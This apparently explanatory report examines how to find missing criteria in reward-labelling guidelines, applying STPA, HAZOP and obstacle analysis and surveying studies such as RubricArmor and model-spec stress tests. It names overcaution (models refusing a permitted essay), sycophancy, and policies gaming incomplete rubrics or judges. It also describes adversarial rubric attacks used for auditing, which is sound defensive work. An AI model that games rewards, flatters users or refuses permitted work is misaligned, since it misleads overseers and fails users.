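In *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems* (1993), Robyn Lutz of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory studied where dangerous software errors come from by examining 387 errors that engineers had found while testing the software of two planetary spacecraft, Voyager and Galileo. Of these, 87 errors on Voyager and 122 on Galileo, or 54% of the total, were safety-related, meaning that their effects could be significant or catastrophic.

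Lutz traced these errors from the fault in the program to the human mistake behind it, and then to the flaw in the development process that made the mistake likely. In about half of the safety-related cases (52% on Voyager and 47% on Galileo), the software had the right function but performed it incorrectly. In others, it left out a necessary operation, often a check that incoming data were reasonable. Wrong limits and conditions were especially dangerous, since 73% of such faults were safety-related.

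The main human mistake behind all these faults was failing to recognise or understand a requirement. Nearly half of the safety-related errors of this kind involved a missing requirement. Faults in how the software interacted with the rest of the spacecraft, however, came overwhelmingly from poor communication between teams. Errors that didn't affect safety were more likely to begin later, during design.

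Lutz therefore advised engineers to identify hazards while they are still working out the requirements. That seems sensible for reward labelling too, but the evidence comes from just two spacecraft. It also includes only errors that testers caught, so it may not represent the ones they miss. A list of hazards also won't help much with requirements that people wrote down and then misunderstood.

### Obstacle analysis

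People tend to write goals as if nothing will go wrong. *Handling Obstacles in Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering* (van Lamsweerde and Letier, 2000) gives the example of a scientific journal that wants every review back within four weeks. A reviewer may be wrong about the deadline, the journal's request may get lost, or the author's file may not open. Each of these is an obstacle to the goal.

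Alrajeh, Kramer and colleagues (2012), in *Generating Obstacle Conditions for Requirements Completeness*, give a formal definition. If $G$ is a goal and $\text{Dom}$ is the set of known facts about the domain, then a condition $O$ is an obstacle when

$$\{O, \text{Dom}\} \models \neg G \quad \text{and} \quad \{O, \text{Dom}\} \not\models \text{false},$$

where $\neg$ means "not". The first part means that the goal fails whenever the obstacle occurs. The second means that the obstacle is possible, given the known facts.

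The analyst first finds as many obstacles to each goal as possible, then estimates how likely and how severe each one is, and finally changes the requirements to deal with the serious ones. A good way to find obstacles is to write down what the goal depends on and negate each item. In Alrajeh and colleagues' example, the goal is that a train stops when the signal is set to stop. The train will stop only if the signal is visible and the driver responds, so the obstacles are a hidden signal and an unresponsive driver.

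The first goal in the health company's table is that a user with a dangerous condition reaches a doctor in time. It depends on at least five things:

| What the goal depends on | Obstacle | Draft criterion |
|---|---|---|
| The response recommends care soon enough | It tells the user to wait six weeks | The response gives a time limit that is safe for the most dangerous likely cause |
| The user has mentioned every danger sign | The user is short of breath and doesn't think to mention it | The response asks about danger signs that the message doesn't cover |
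| The user reads the advice | The advice comes at the bottom of a long page | The response puts urgent advice first |
| The user believes the advice applies | Another sentence claims that runners don't get blood clots | The response contains no false reason to delay or avoid care |
| The user can get to a doctor | It is Sunday night and the surgery is closed | The response says where to go when the surgery is closed |

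An obstacle doesn't always require a new criterion. Van Lamsweerde and Letier also suggest giving responsibility to somebody else or weakening the goal. For example, the company could show emergency numbers on every page of its app. It could also accept that it can promise clear advice but can't guarantee that every user will reach a clinic.

The second step, estimating likelihood, needs more care in reward labelling than in running a journal, because a reward can make a rare fault common, while setting a deadline doesn't make lost requests more common. Suppose that, of the two answers about the sore calf, the dangerous one earns 1.0 and the other 0.6, and that the policy writes the dangerous one 1% of the time before training. Under the formula that Shapira and colleagues use, with $\beta$ at 10, training multiplies the odds of the dangerous answer by $e^{10 \times 0.4}$, or about 55. If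 there are no other answers, the policy then writes the dangerous one about 36% of the time. An auditor should therefore not dismiss an obstacle just because the current model rarely produces it.

*4D-ARE* (2026), a method for specifying agents built on language models, makes a related criticism. It argues that goal-based methods treat obstacles as exceptions, whereas these agents need prohibitions as primary constraints. For labelling, that would mean writing absence-based criteria at the same time as presence-based ones, instead of adding them after something goes wrong.

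### HAZOP

Chemical engineers developed the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, to find ways a plant might depart from its design. *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) describes how a leader and five or six analysts from different disciplines usually look for deviations, then for their causes and consequences. The team uses a fixed set of guide words as prompts. If the design calls for coolant to flow into a reactor, "no" suggests a blocked pipe and "reverse" suggests coolant flowing backwards.

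The same words work on a criterion. Criterion 3 is meant to produce advice on when to see a doctor, which could go wrong in these ways:

- **No:** The response doesn't mention a doctor.
- **More:** It sends a user with hiccups to the emergency department.
- **Less:** It vaguely suggests "getting that looked at sometime".
- **As well as:** It gives the right advice and adds that runners needn't worry.
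- **Part of:** It recommends a doctor but doesn't say when to go.
- **Reverse:** It tells the user to stay away from doctors.
- **Late:** It gives the advice after a page of background.
- **Other than:** It sends a user with a blood clot to a massage therapist.

The guideline clearly penalises only the first and sixth of these. "As well as" is the most useful guide word for finding omissions because it prompts the team to consider content that no criterion mentions. The team could use it to find the invented dose of aspirin, although somebody would still have to think of medicines.

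Applying eight guide words to five criteria produces 40 questions, which a team could discuss in an afternoon. Applying them to 40,000 prompt-specific rubrics with at least seven criteria each would produce more than two million questions, so a team would again have to check only the instructions for writing the rubrics and a sample of the rubrics.

Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, considered using HAZOP to analyse an AI company but decided against it because it assumes well-defined parts with a clear purpose and doesn't allow for an adversary. The first objection matters less for a single criterion, which usually has a clear purpose. The second is more serious, because training optimises for whatever earns reward, including deviations that no team would think of.

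### STPA with reward as the control action

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Leveson has developed since 2004, treats accidents as failures of control. It can find dangers that arise when every part works as designed, as when a judge correctly applies an incomplete guideline. The analyst first defines the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them, then draws the system as controllers and the processes they control. Next, the analyst identifies unsafe control actions and works out how each could happen.

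The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) illustrates the third step with the automatic brakes of an aircraft. A braking command can be unsafe in four ways:

1. The system doesn't brake after landing.
2. It brakes during a normal take-off.
3. It brakes too late after touchdown.
4. It stops braking before the aircraft has slowed to a safe speed, or, with some other commands, continues for too long.

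An analyst writes each unsafe control action in five parts: the controller, the type of error, the action, the context and a link to the hazard. The context is essential because engineers wouldn't have included a command that was always unsafe. For example, giving credit for naming likely causes is reasonable when the user has a sore calf, but when the user has crushing chest pain, it may teach the policy to discuss causes before it mentions an ambulance.

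For reward labelling, the controller is the judge together with the program that adds up its verdicts. The control action is giving credit, the controlled process is the policy, and the policy's new responses are the feedback. The losses are that somebody dies or suffers an avoidable injury. Four hazards could lead to them:

- **H1:** The policy becomes less likely to direct people with dangerous conditions to care in time.
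- **H2:** The policy becomes more likely to give false reassurance.
- **H3:** The policy becomes more likely to put urgent advice where users miss it.
- **H4:** The policy becomes more likely to add needless material, some of it false.

The auditor can now go through the ways in which giving credit could be unsafe:

| Type | Unsafe credit | Hazard | Draft criterion | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing | "Call an ambulance now" is correct, but earns nothing under criterion 3 because it doesn't mention a doctor | H1 | The response directs anyone with signs of an emergency to emergency care | Presence-based |
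| Given | The long answer about the calf earns full marks despite its false reassurance | H2 | The response contains no false reason to delay or avoid care | Absence-based |
| Mistimed | A warning earns full credit even though it comes too late in the response | H3 | No background material comes before urgent advice | Absence-based |
| Lasts too long | Credit keeps rising as the policy adds text that the user doesn't need | H4 | The response contains nothing irrelevant to the user's decision | Absence-based |
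| Ends too soon | Credit for warning signs stops after two, so the policy has no reason to mention coughing up blood | H1 | The response lists every sign that calls for an ambulance | Presence-based |

Three of the five draft criteria are absence-based, but presence-based criteria carried about 90% of the weight in the medical rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues studied. STPA produces more absence-based criteria because the analyst has to consider when giving credit would do harm, while someone listing the contents of a good answer considers only when credit is due.

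Some rows fit the method better than others. In the third, only the warning is late, not the credit, so a strict analyst would class it as credit given in the wrong context. A true timing error could occur in a conversation if the judge gives credit for naming a cause before the policy has asked about breathlessness. The fourth row is more relevant to long, prompt-specific rubrics than to the health guideline, where credit stops at 1.0. The first row may not be an omission, because a sensible judge could read "doctor" to include an ambulance crew. In that case, rewording criterion 3 would be enough.

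Reward also varies in amount, and Leveson and Thomas recommend checking whether a control action is too large or too small. An auditor can use this check to also catch a criterion against false statements that has too little weight to matter.

The last step separates missing criteria from other faults. A false reassurance could earn full marks because no criterion forbids it, because the judge doesn't know it is false, or because the judge never sees the part of the conversation that would reveal the error. Only the first cause calls for a new criterion. The judge needs better reference material in the second case and the whole conversation in the third.

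The *STPA Handbook* also recommends listing an unsafe action even if a safeguard exists, since it may fail. If the health company filters dangerous doses out of its model's answers, the auditor should still list credit for a dangerous dose as an unsafe action, because training would otherwise make the model more dependent on the filter. If an unsafe action doesn't lead to any listed hazard, a hazard may be missing. For instance, an auditor might object to credit for recommending the company's own expensive clinic but find no hazard to link it to. The list of losses covers death and injury but not money that users spend on care they don't need. Adding that loss also adds a row to the traceability table.

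### What the methods find and miss

Alrajeh and colleagues tested a tool that automates much of the search for obstacles. One program looks for a sequence of events that violates a goal and a sequence that achieves it. A second program then proposes conditions that would explain the difference. An engineer chooses the likely and severe ones, and the search repeats with those conditions excluded until no violations remain.

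They applied the tool to the London Ambulance Service, whose failures an official inquiry examined in the early 1990s. The tool found all the obstacles that van Lamsweerde and Letier had derived by hand, plus some new ones. Some of the obstacles that the earlier catalogue of patterns hadn't produced were related to failures in the inquiry report, in which ambulances did not attend an incident because of incorrect allocation.

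That is good evidence that experts working by hand miss obstacles, but it doesn't show how many the tool missed, because the main comparison was with the manual list. Van Lamsweerde also worked on both papers. Some of the tool's proposals were too general, such as treating an unresponsive driver as an obstacle even when the signal wasn't set to stop. The tool also needs goals in formal logic, so a company can't simply give it the sentence "nobody stays at home because of a false reassurance".

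Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, compared STPA with two older methods, fault tree analysis and failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA). Fault tree analysis works down from an accident to its causes, while FMEA starts with the ways each component could fail and traces the effects. Three groups of seven students used each method once, on train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision warning system. They had two hours of training before each task and up to two hours to complete it.

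| Method | Share of the safety requirements found | Share of the types of requirement found | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 60% | 94 minutes |
| Fault tree analysis | 23% | 30% | 88 minutes |

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner call the first measure recall, but the three figures add up to 100%, so they are shares of what the students reported. They leave out any requirement that all the groups missed. STPA took longest, but going by these averages, it produced about 10% more requirements per minute than FMEA. The comparison rests on only nine group sessions by people with little experience of safety analysis, so this small lead could easily disappear with professionals.

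Other comparisons differ on how much STPA adds. Sulaman and colleagues applied FMEA and STPA to the same collision avoidance system for cars and got similar results. *A comparison of hazard analysis methods capability for safety requirements generation* rates STPA above functional hazard analysis, which examines the ways each function could fail. Teikari (2014), in a review for the Finnish research centre VTT, notes that in some systems STPA has found faults that fault trees, FMEA and HAZOP missed. Leveson's comparison with a standard aviation procedure also favoured STPA, particularly for hazards involving software and human factors, but Leveson developed the method.

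None of these comparisons used a labelling guideline. A company could run its own by giving the same guideline to three small groups, each with a different method, and comparing the missing criteria they find. Until then, it can choose a method based on what it already has or what it is worried about. Obstacle analysis suits a team with a good list of goals, HAZOP suits one with a draft guideline, and STPA fits best when the team is worried about what the policy will learn from the reward.

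### Recent uses on AI systems

Researchers have begun to apply these methods to AI, though mostly not to reward labelling. In *From Failure to Alignment*, Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) apply obstacle analysis to a car that must brake for pedestrians. They generate varied scenes in a driving simulator, group the cases in which the car fails to brake, and treat each group as evidence of an obstacle. The failures included scenes with children, pedestrians crossing from left to right, or bad weather.

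They first check whether a failure falls within the conditions the car is meant to handle. Extreme fog may fall outside them, in which case the specification should say so. For failures within those conditions, they consider changing the system, refining the requirement or making a hidden assumption explicit. A health company could sort bad answers similarly. If an answer gives an unsafe dose for a child, the guideline needs a criterion for that, but if the dose is for a dog, the guideline may only need to exclude questions about animals.

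Carlucci and colleagues applied STPA and two related methods to a generic AI company that lets an AI agent write code internally. One related method checks early descriptions of a system for missing responsibilities and feedback, and the other examines how ordinary variations in people's work can combine to cause harm. The three methods found different problems. Public documents often didn't identify who was responsible for a decision, delays could make an otherwise sound intervention useless, and everyday variation could gradually weaken safeguards.

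All three problems could affect a labelling guideline. The guideline may have no owner, an annotator's report may reach the training team after the run has finished, or judges may grow more lenient over time. Analysing a single response would not reveal any of them. The findings are only candidates, though, because Carlucci and colleagues worked from public documents about a hypothetical company. They also say other analysts could plausibly identify a different set of hazards.

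*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to an AI tool that itself performs hazard analysis. The hazards included governing principles that change between runs, results that come from different model versions without anyone noticing, and a tampered description that steers the analysis. A judge model in a training pipeline could have the same problems. If someone edits the guideline during training, rewards from before and after the edit no longer mean the same thing.

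Language models can also help with the analysis. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) proposes using them to list unsafe control actions and the ways they could occur more quickly, with links back to each hazard and loss. That would be useful for a company with thousands of rubrics. But letting the same model write the rubric, list the hazards and judge the responses would be risky, since it could make the same omission each time.

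### Harms that nobody can list

A sceptic could object that all these methods depend on somebody thinking of the harm, while the worst harms are those nobody can list. The formal results don't answer this objection. Alrajeh and colleagues call a set of obstacles domain-complete when ruling them all out guarantees the goal:

$$\{\neg O_1, \dots, \neg O_n, \text{Dom}\} \models G$$

They point out that this kind of completeness is limited by what people know about the domain. In the train example, the tool reports the unresponsive driver and the hidden signal as a complete set. It leaves out brake failure because the description it works from doesn't mention brakes.

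The *STPA Handbook* calls its four types of unsafe control action "provably complete". A control action is either missing or given, and one that is given may come at the wrong time or last for the wrong length of time. Only the types are complete, so an analyst still has to think of the contexts in which each type does harm. The table for the health guideline has a row for credit that should not have been given, but an analyst who had never heard of blood clots might leave the false reassurance to runners out of that row.

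An analyst doesn't have to list every route to a harm. H2 covers every false reassurance, as does the matching goal in the traceability table. The losses at the top of the analysis are much easier to list than the sentences at the bottom, because it's obvious that a patient could die.

The hard part is choosing how broad to make the criterion. One as broad as "The response harms nobody" covers every harm, including those not yet discovered, but a judge can't apply it reliably. One as narrow as "The response doesn't say that exercise prevents blood clots" is easy to apply but catches almost no other harm. The draft criterion against false reasons to delay or avoid care is a reasonable compromise, because a judge can find each reason in the response and check whether it is true.

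Some serious failures come from known problems, such as the sycophancy of GPT-4o. A list of hazards is useful against these if somebody turns each entry into a criterion and a test.

The objection is stronger for harms that can't be seen in any single response. Suppose 10,000 users a week ask about a sore calf, and 1% of them have a blood clot. A policy of telling everyone to see a doctor the same day is cautious in each case, but if all the users follow the advice, 9,900 people without a clot will need an appointment each week. A judge that reads one response at a time can't detect this. The company would have to get figures from clinics and decide how many unnecessary visits are acceptable for each clot that doctors catch early.

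A team that works from one list of hazards may overlook whatever the list omits, as the mechanics did with the pruned fault tree. It is therefore better for an emergency doctor, a pharmacist and someone who handles complaints to write separate lists before combining them. The combined list should stay open to additions, since engineers on spacecraft projects continue to discover requirements after deployment (Lutz and Mikulski, 2004, *Ongoing Requirements Discovery in High-Integrity Systems*).

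## Testing the criteria with responses that should fail

Scoring actual responses can expose gaps that a list of hazards misses, since a bad answer with full marks reveals a problem even if nobody predicted it. Mahmoud and colleagues found such a problem by comparing judges with and without the rubric, but they needed a trained model, and the comparison didn't show which criteria to add. Other methods look for specific bad answers, and some can be used before training begins.

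### Attacking and repairing a rubric

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, present RubricArmor, a method for attacking a rubric before the policy gets the chance. It starts with a rubric that a language model has written for one prompt, and repeats four steps:

1. An attacker model reads the prompt and the rubric. It writes a complete answer that should satisfy every criterion and still fail the user badly, and it describes the defect.
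2. The usual judge scores the answer. If the answer earns full reward, a separate quality judge reads the prompt, the answer and the described defect, but not the rubric. It decides whether the defect is real and does substantial harm.
3. A repair model makes the smallest change to the rubric that would catch this defect and similar ones.
4. The usual judge scores the same answer under the new rubric. A review model then checks that the lost marks come from the defect and that the change doesn't penalise valid answers.

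Let $s(x, y; \mathcal{R})$ be the share of criteria in rubric $\mathcal{R}$ that answer $y$ to prompt $x$ meets. An attack $y_t$ on the current rubric $\mathcal{R}_t$ succeeds when

$$s(x, y_t; \mathcal{R}_t) = 1 \quad \text{and} \quad q_t = 1,$$

where $q_t = 1$ means that the quality judge has confirmed the defect. The method accepts a revised rubric $\mathcal{R}'$ if $s(x, y_t; \mathcal{R}') < 1$, which means that the same answer no longer earns full reward, and the review model approves the change. The process stops after seven rounds, or after three in a row without an accepted revision. The models also keep a record of earlier attacks and repairs, so that a new repair is less likely to undo an old one.

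In a hypothetical round on the health guideline, the attacker answers the user with the sore calf with the long response that tells keen runners not to worry about blood clots, and describes the defect as a false reassurance that could keep a runner with a clot at home. The answer scores 1.0, and the quality judge confirms the defect. The repair model adds a sixth criterion, "The response contains no false reason to delay or avoid care". The answer now meets five of the six criteria, so its score falls to 0.83. The review model approves the change, and the new guideline replaces the old one.

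But the short, true answer, which only tells the user to have a doctor look at the calf today, meets four of the six criteria and scores 0.67. The dangerous answer still scores higher, though the gap has shrunk from 0.4 to 0.17. RubricArmor checks that the bad answer loses some reward, but not that it falls below a better answer. An auditor can add that check by keeping a good answer to each test prompt and scoring both answers after every repair. This repair fails that check, and the new criterion probably needs more weight.

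For the same reason, RubricArmor ignores attacks that earn less than full reward. But an attack that scores 0.8 can also do damage if every better answer scores 0.6.

### What the RubricArmor experiments found

Yang, Zhang and colleagues first tested the rubrics without training any models. They used nine sets of response pairs in which one response is known to be better, covering subjects such as mathematics, code, chat and safety. A rubric is correct on a pair if the better response scores higher, and a tie counts as half. On average, rubrics from RubricArmor were correct on 77.09% of pairs, compared with 70.11% for rubrics that the same model wrote directly from the prompt. The best competing method, ChasingTail, which refines criteria by looking for differences between good responses, scored 73.97%.

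The researchers also removed parts of the method to see what mattered:

| Version | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rubric written directly from the prompt | 70.11% |
| The attacker describes possible defects but writes no answer | 71.69% |
| The attacker writes an answer that meets the rubric, without trying to make it bad | 72.80% |
| Full method | 77.09% |

Describing possible defects is similar to asking a model to proofread the rubric, and it added only 1.6 points. On one set of chat responses, it lowered accuracy from 74.67% to 69.08%. The researchers suggest that repairs for unconfirmed defects can penalise good answers. This is a good reason to require an actual bad answer before adding a criterion. The third version in the table also lacked the quality judge, so the experiment doesn't separate the benefit of trying to write a bad answer from the benefit of confirming that it is bad.

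On one group of test sets, the average rubric grew only from 4.36 criteria to 4.66, so most repairs must have reworded or replaced existing criteria. Many of the faults were therefore probably closer to ambiguity than to omission. Some were true omissions. For example, one rubric required only the capital of France, so an answer that placed Paris in Asia got full marks.

The researchers then used the rubrics to train three small policies on 2,000 real user requests and measured each policy in five ways. RubricArmor came first in 13 of the 15 comparisons, sometimes narrowly. On AlpacaEval, a test in which a judge compares responses with those of a reference model, RubricArmor raised the smallest policy's length-adjusted win rate from 15.6% to 24.3%, while ChasingTail raised it to 22.8%. With a newer policy, RubricArmor led the next best method by only 0.3 points.

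The policies also improved by an average of 2.0 to 3.3 points on a hard set of health questions with criteria written by physicians. On accuracy alone, however, the smallest policy rose by only 0.4 points, less than with the unrepaired rubrics. That is a little disappointing, because the attacks should expose false claims, among other faults.

### Full marks without a missing criterion

Sometimes an attack succeeds because the judge gives credit for something that isn't in the answer. *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) describes a patient who has had a stent fitted and wants to know how often to go for check-ups, and whether that depends on the region. One criterion requires the response to ask where the patient lives. The response only noted that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge gave it credit anyway.

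To find out how common this is, Fan and Yoon took 1,000 responses from training that the judge had marked as correct. They had GPT-5.5 delete everything a particular criterion required but leave general remarks in place. Of the criteria credited before the deletion, GPT-4o-mini still credited 82.0% and GPT-5.4-mini 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 deleted the general remarks instead, the figures were 93.1% and 95.0%. Deleting the required content therefore reduced credit more than deleting general remarks did, but much less than it should have.

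An attacker can earn full marks from judges like these by saying very little. An auditor should therefore have a stronger judge rescore each successful attack, and look for a loosely worded or missing criterion only if the answer keeps its marks.

*Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution* (2026) describes a bad answer that even a stronger judge would probably pass. The task is to assign codes to a patient's diagnoses. The answer lists an external cause code, which records how an injury happened, as the main diagnosis. The coding rules forbid this, but the answer meets all four criteria because the rubric requires only that the code appear. The paper also warns that negative criteria cover only the errors their writer anticipated, so adding a few may not stop the next attack. *Rubricon* (2026), which also turns flaws in adversarial responses into criteria, tries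 to reduce this problem by requiring each new criterion to catch other responses with the same underlying fault.

Attacks can also measure coverage. In *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026), GPT-4o reads rubrics for 400 prompts and writes answers that try to satisfy each rubric while being poor in ways it doesn't cover. GPT-4o then rates the answers from 0 to 10. A high rating indicates good coverage, because even an answer written to exploit the rubric had to be decent. But a weak attacker makes every rubric look better, so it is safer to compare two versions of a guideline under the same attacker than to treat a rating of, say, 7 as a pass.

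### Scenarios on which models disagree

An auditor can also look for faults in a document by giving the same difficult request to several models that one company trained on it. If the models behave very differently, the document may not settle how to respond.

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues tried this on a large scale in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models* (2025). They started with 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, such as "diplomatic cooperation", and drew 150,000 random pairs. For each pair, a language model wrote a user request that forces a trade-off between the two values. It also wrote versions in which the user clearly leans towards one value, because a neutral question is often easy to answer safely. After removing failed attempts, the researchers had more than 410,000 scenarios.

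Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered them. For each scenario, Claude 4 Opus wrote descriptions of possible answers, from one that strongly opposes a value (0) to one that strongly favours it (6), and then matched each actual answer to the closest description. The disagreement among a set of models $M$ on scenario $x$ is

$$D(x, M) = \max_{v \in \{v_1, v_2\}} \text{SD}\left(\{r_i^v\}_{i \in M}\right),$$

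where $r_i^v$ is the score of model $i$ on value $v$ and SD is the standard deviation.

Suppose a user with a swollen calf plans to run a marathon on Sunday and wants only to know how to tape the calf. The two values are protecting health and respecting the user's choice. Five models score 6, 5, 5, 1 and 1 on protecting health, a standard deviation of 2.15. They score 2, 2, 3, 5 and 5 on respecting the user's choice, a standard deviation of 1.36. $D$ is the larger of the two standard deviations, 2.15. Zhang and colleagues treat a $D$ of 1.5 or more as high, because at least two models must then differ by at least three points.

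The next step was to check five OpenAI models against OpenAI's Model Spec of April 2025. Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each read the whole document and judged whether every response complied. A response failed if a majority called it non-compliant or ambiguous. These are the results for two samples of 1,000 scenarios:

| Result | Random scenarios | Scenarios with high disagreement among OpenAI models |
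|---|---|---|
| All five models comply | 76.1% | 17.9% |
| At least one fails | 23.9% | 82.1% |
| All five fail | 1.1% | 5.1% |

When the researchers sorted scenarios more finely by disagreement, all five models failed on 9.7% of those with high disagreement and 0.7% of those with low disagreement. Five different answers should make it more likely that at least one complies, so when all five fail, Zhang and colleagues argue that the document itself is probably at fault. In the cases they read, they found contradictory principles, such as assuming good intentions and avoiding risky information, and ambiguous phrases, such as "objective point of view".

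The judges' disagreement makes these figures less reliable. Their Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement among several raters, was 0.42, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1% of responses, while the other two judges flagged about 36% each. If one judge's objection is enough to fail a response, the share of high-disagreement scenarios on which all five models fail rises from 9.7% to 49.4%. One of the judges, o3, was also among the five models tested.

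Forced trade-offs also call for care because they can make a model look as if it has a firm priority when it doesn't. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 models to choose between values, first with only two options and then with "equal preference" and "depends" as well. When the comparisons were abstract and the extra options were available, the models avoided taking a side between 48.2% and 100% of the time. The problem is smaller in the disagreement test, because the models write free answers and the scale has a neutral middle. Even so, a scenario built around two randomly chosen values may be one that few users would ever raise.

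### Is the document or the training at fault?

When all five models fail, the cause could also be their training. They come from one company and probably share data and methods, so they may share flaws. A hard scenario can also cause both disagreement and failure, even if the document is clear.

In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, a user asks for an essay arguing that vaccines cause more harm than good, and all five OpenAI models refuse. The judges found that the refusals break the Model Spec, which requires models to present views from anywhere on a spectrum of opinion. The document has a similar example about a tobacco company, in which the model should help without moralising. The researchers see a conflict between presenting all views and sticking to scientific facts. But five identical refusals would also be expected if every model had been trained to avoid the subject, regardless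 of the document's wording.

To separate the two explanations, someone could write the missing essay by hand, label it clearly as one side of an argument, and have the same judges score it. If the essay passes, the document allows a compliant answer and the models failed to give it, so training is the likelier cause. If the essay fails for breaking the rule on facts, and a refusal fails for breaking the rule on opinions, the document contradicts itself. Zhang and colleagues didn't report running this test.

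Universal failure is also a poor sign of an *omission*, because a response can fail only by breaking something in the document, and a missing rule can't be broken. Omissions are more likely to turn up where the models behave very differently but all pass. In one such scenario, a user in a dangerous area asks how to build tools for self-defence. Every OpenAI model refuses to explain how to make a gun, but only some suggest safer ways to protect oneself. The judges passed them all. If OpenAI prefers the more helpful answers, the document needed to include that preference.

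The 17.9% of high-disagreement scenarios in which every model complied may therefore be more useful for finding missing criteria than the 5.1% in which every model failed. Someone still has to read them, because some differences between responses don't matter and the guidelines allow others on purpose.

OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec in October 2026, so these rates apply to an older document and older models, but the method should still work. The health company could give several models the five criteria and the marathon question, then look for answers that differ greatly but all score 1.0. It would then have to decide whether telling the runner how to tape the calf deserves the same reward as recommending a doctor's visit first.

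### Finding criteria during training

A guideline can pass every adversarial test before training and fail later, because the policy learns to write answers that nobody had seen during testing. In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025) look for new criteria during training.

At each training step, the current policy generates eight responses to a prompt, and an older version of the policy generates another eight. A language model compares them in pairs, lists differences that the rubric doesn't cover, looks for signs of reward hacking and turns what it finds into new weighted criteria. Merging duplicates leaves about eight new criteria. The judge then scores the responses on the old and new criteria together. Changing the criteria between steps doesn't make GRPO's comparisons unfair, because it compares only responses to the same prompt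 within a step.

Rezaei and colleagues justify this with a bound on how far a missing criterion can mislead training. They assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of criteria, some of which are in the rubric. If $g_U$ is the change that the true reward would make to the policy and $g_R$ is the change that the rubric makes, then

$$\lVert g_U - g_R \rVert_2 \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta \rVert^2\right]} \; \lVert w_I \rVert_1.$$

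The square root measures how sensitive the policy's choices are to small changes in its parameters. The last term is the total weight of the missing criteria. If the health guideline lacks three criteria with a weight of 1 each, the total is 3, and adding one of them lowers it to 2. The formula gives only an upper limit, so a guideline with a lot of missing weight may still do little harm on some prompts. It also doesn't help find the missing criteria.

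The experiments used a policy with 7 billion parameters and rubrics written by people. The table shows results with those rubrics alone, with extra criteria that a model derived from single responses, and with extra criteria from comparisons against the previous version of the policy:

| Test | Human-written criteria | With criteria from single responses | With criteria from comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
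| AlpacaEval, win rate | 46.4% | 48.1% | 55.0% |
| AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | 28.0% | 29.4% | 30.4% |
| Arena-Hard, win rate on difficult requests | 52.4% | 51.1% | 56.5% |
| GPQA-Diamond, accuracy on science questions | 36.2% | 33.6% | 38.1% |

Comparisons worked better than single responses on every test in the table. But the gain on AlpacaEval fell from 8.6 points to 2.4 after adjusting for length, so much of it may come from longer answers, which incomplete rubrics also tend to encourage.

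Some of the new criteria concerned habits that few people would think to forbid in advance. One criterion, for a chemistry question, required the response not to switch languages halfway through. Others required responses to avoid listing too much. The instructions allow only positive weights, so when a criterion is about something a response shouldn't do, the model has to phrase it as something the response "avoids".

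The new criteria came from one training run and may not make a better guideline for the next. Fan and Yoon tested something similar with MetaRubric, which also changes a rubric during training, mostly by clarifying criteria and adjusting weights. On a set of hard health questions, a policy scored 8.83 before training and 13.02 after training with the changing rubric. A policy trained from the start on the final version of that rubric scored only 9.04. Each result comes from a single training run, but an auditor who inherits a rubric from an earlier model should probably test it again.

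### Brainstorming and reading outputs

Teams without a training run to watch can ask people or a model to brainstorm requirements, or read a sample of outputs and note what goes wrong. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) gives some idea of what each approach produces, although it covers instructions for applications rather than reward labelling.

They collected 60 requirements for three tasks: giving travel advice, describing products and explaining code. GPT-4o extracted some from existing prompts, brainstormed others and derived the rest from mistakes in model outputs. People then removed the less important ones. The researchers left some requirements out of each prompt and counted how often a model met them anyway, in at least 98% of its outputs:

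| Source | Share of the 60 requirements | How often models met them unprompted |
|---|---|---|
| Model outputs | 41.7% | 21.5% |
| Existing prompts | 35.0% | 65.2% |
| Brainstorming | 23.3% | 40.0% |

Across all sources, models met unstated requirements in 41.1% of cases. They most often missed requirements found by reading outputs. This is partly because those requirements came from mistakes in the outputs, but it still makes reading outputs a good way to find criteria that would change a policy's behaviour. Models also struggled with requirements that apply only in certain conditions, such as warning travellers about bad weather, and met 22.9% of these when they were unstated.

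Leaving out a criterion just because the policy already meets it would be risky. When developers moved to a newer version of a model, unstated requirements were almost twice as likely as stated ones to show a drop of more than 20%. Training on a reward puts much more pressure on a model's behaviour than a version change does, so a policy that is truthful today may need a criterion for truth to stay truthful.

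Reading outputs is also slow when a fault is rare. Yang, Shi and colleagues estimate the number of outputs that somebody must read to notice a missing requirement with probability $p_s$:

$$N = \frac{\log(1 - p_s)}{\log(1 - p_{\text{relevant}} \cdot p_{\text{violated}} \cdot p_{\text{noticed}})}$$

If a requirement applies to 20% of outputs, the model breaks it in half of those and the reader always notices, the reader needs 29 outputs for a 95% chance of finding it. Now suppose that 1% of health questions come from keen runners with signs of a blood clot, that 5% of the answers to those runners contain the false reassurance and that the reader notices it half the time. The reader would then need about 12,000 answers for the same chance. An attacker model can write such an answer on its first try, but only if it comes up with this case.

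The researchers also drew up 20 requirements for health advice in the same way. All 20 require something to be present, such as a disclaimer or a list of possible conditions. One requires information on medicines, "including side effects and dosages", but none requires the dosage to be right, so an answer with an invented dose of aspirin could meet all 20. Combining several sources of requirements evidently doesn't prevent the bias towards criteria that only check whether something is present.

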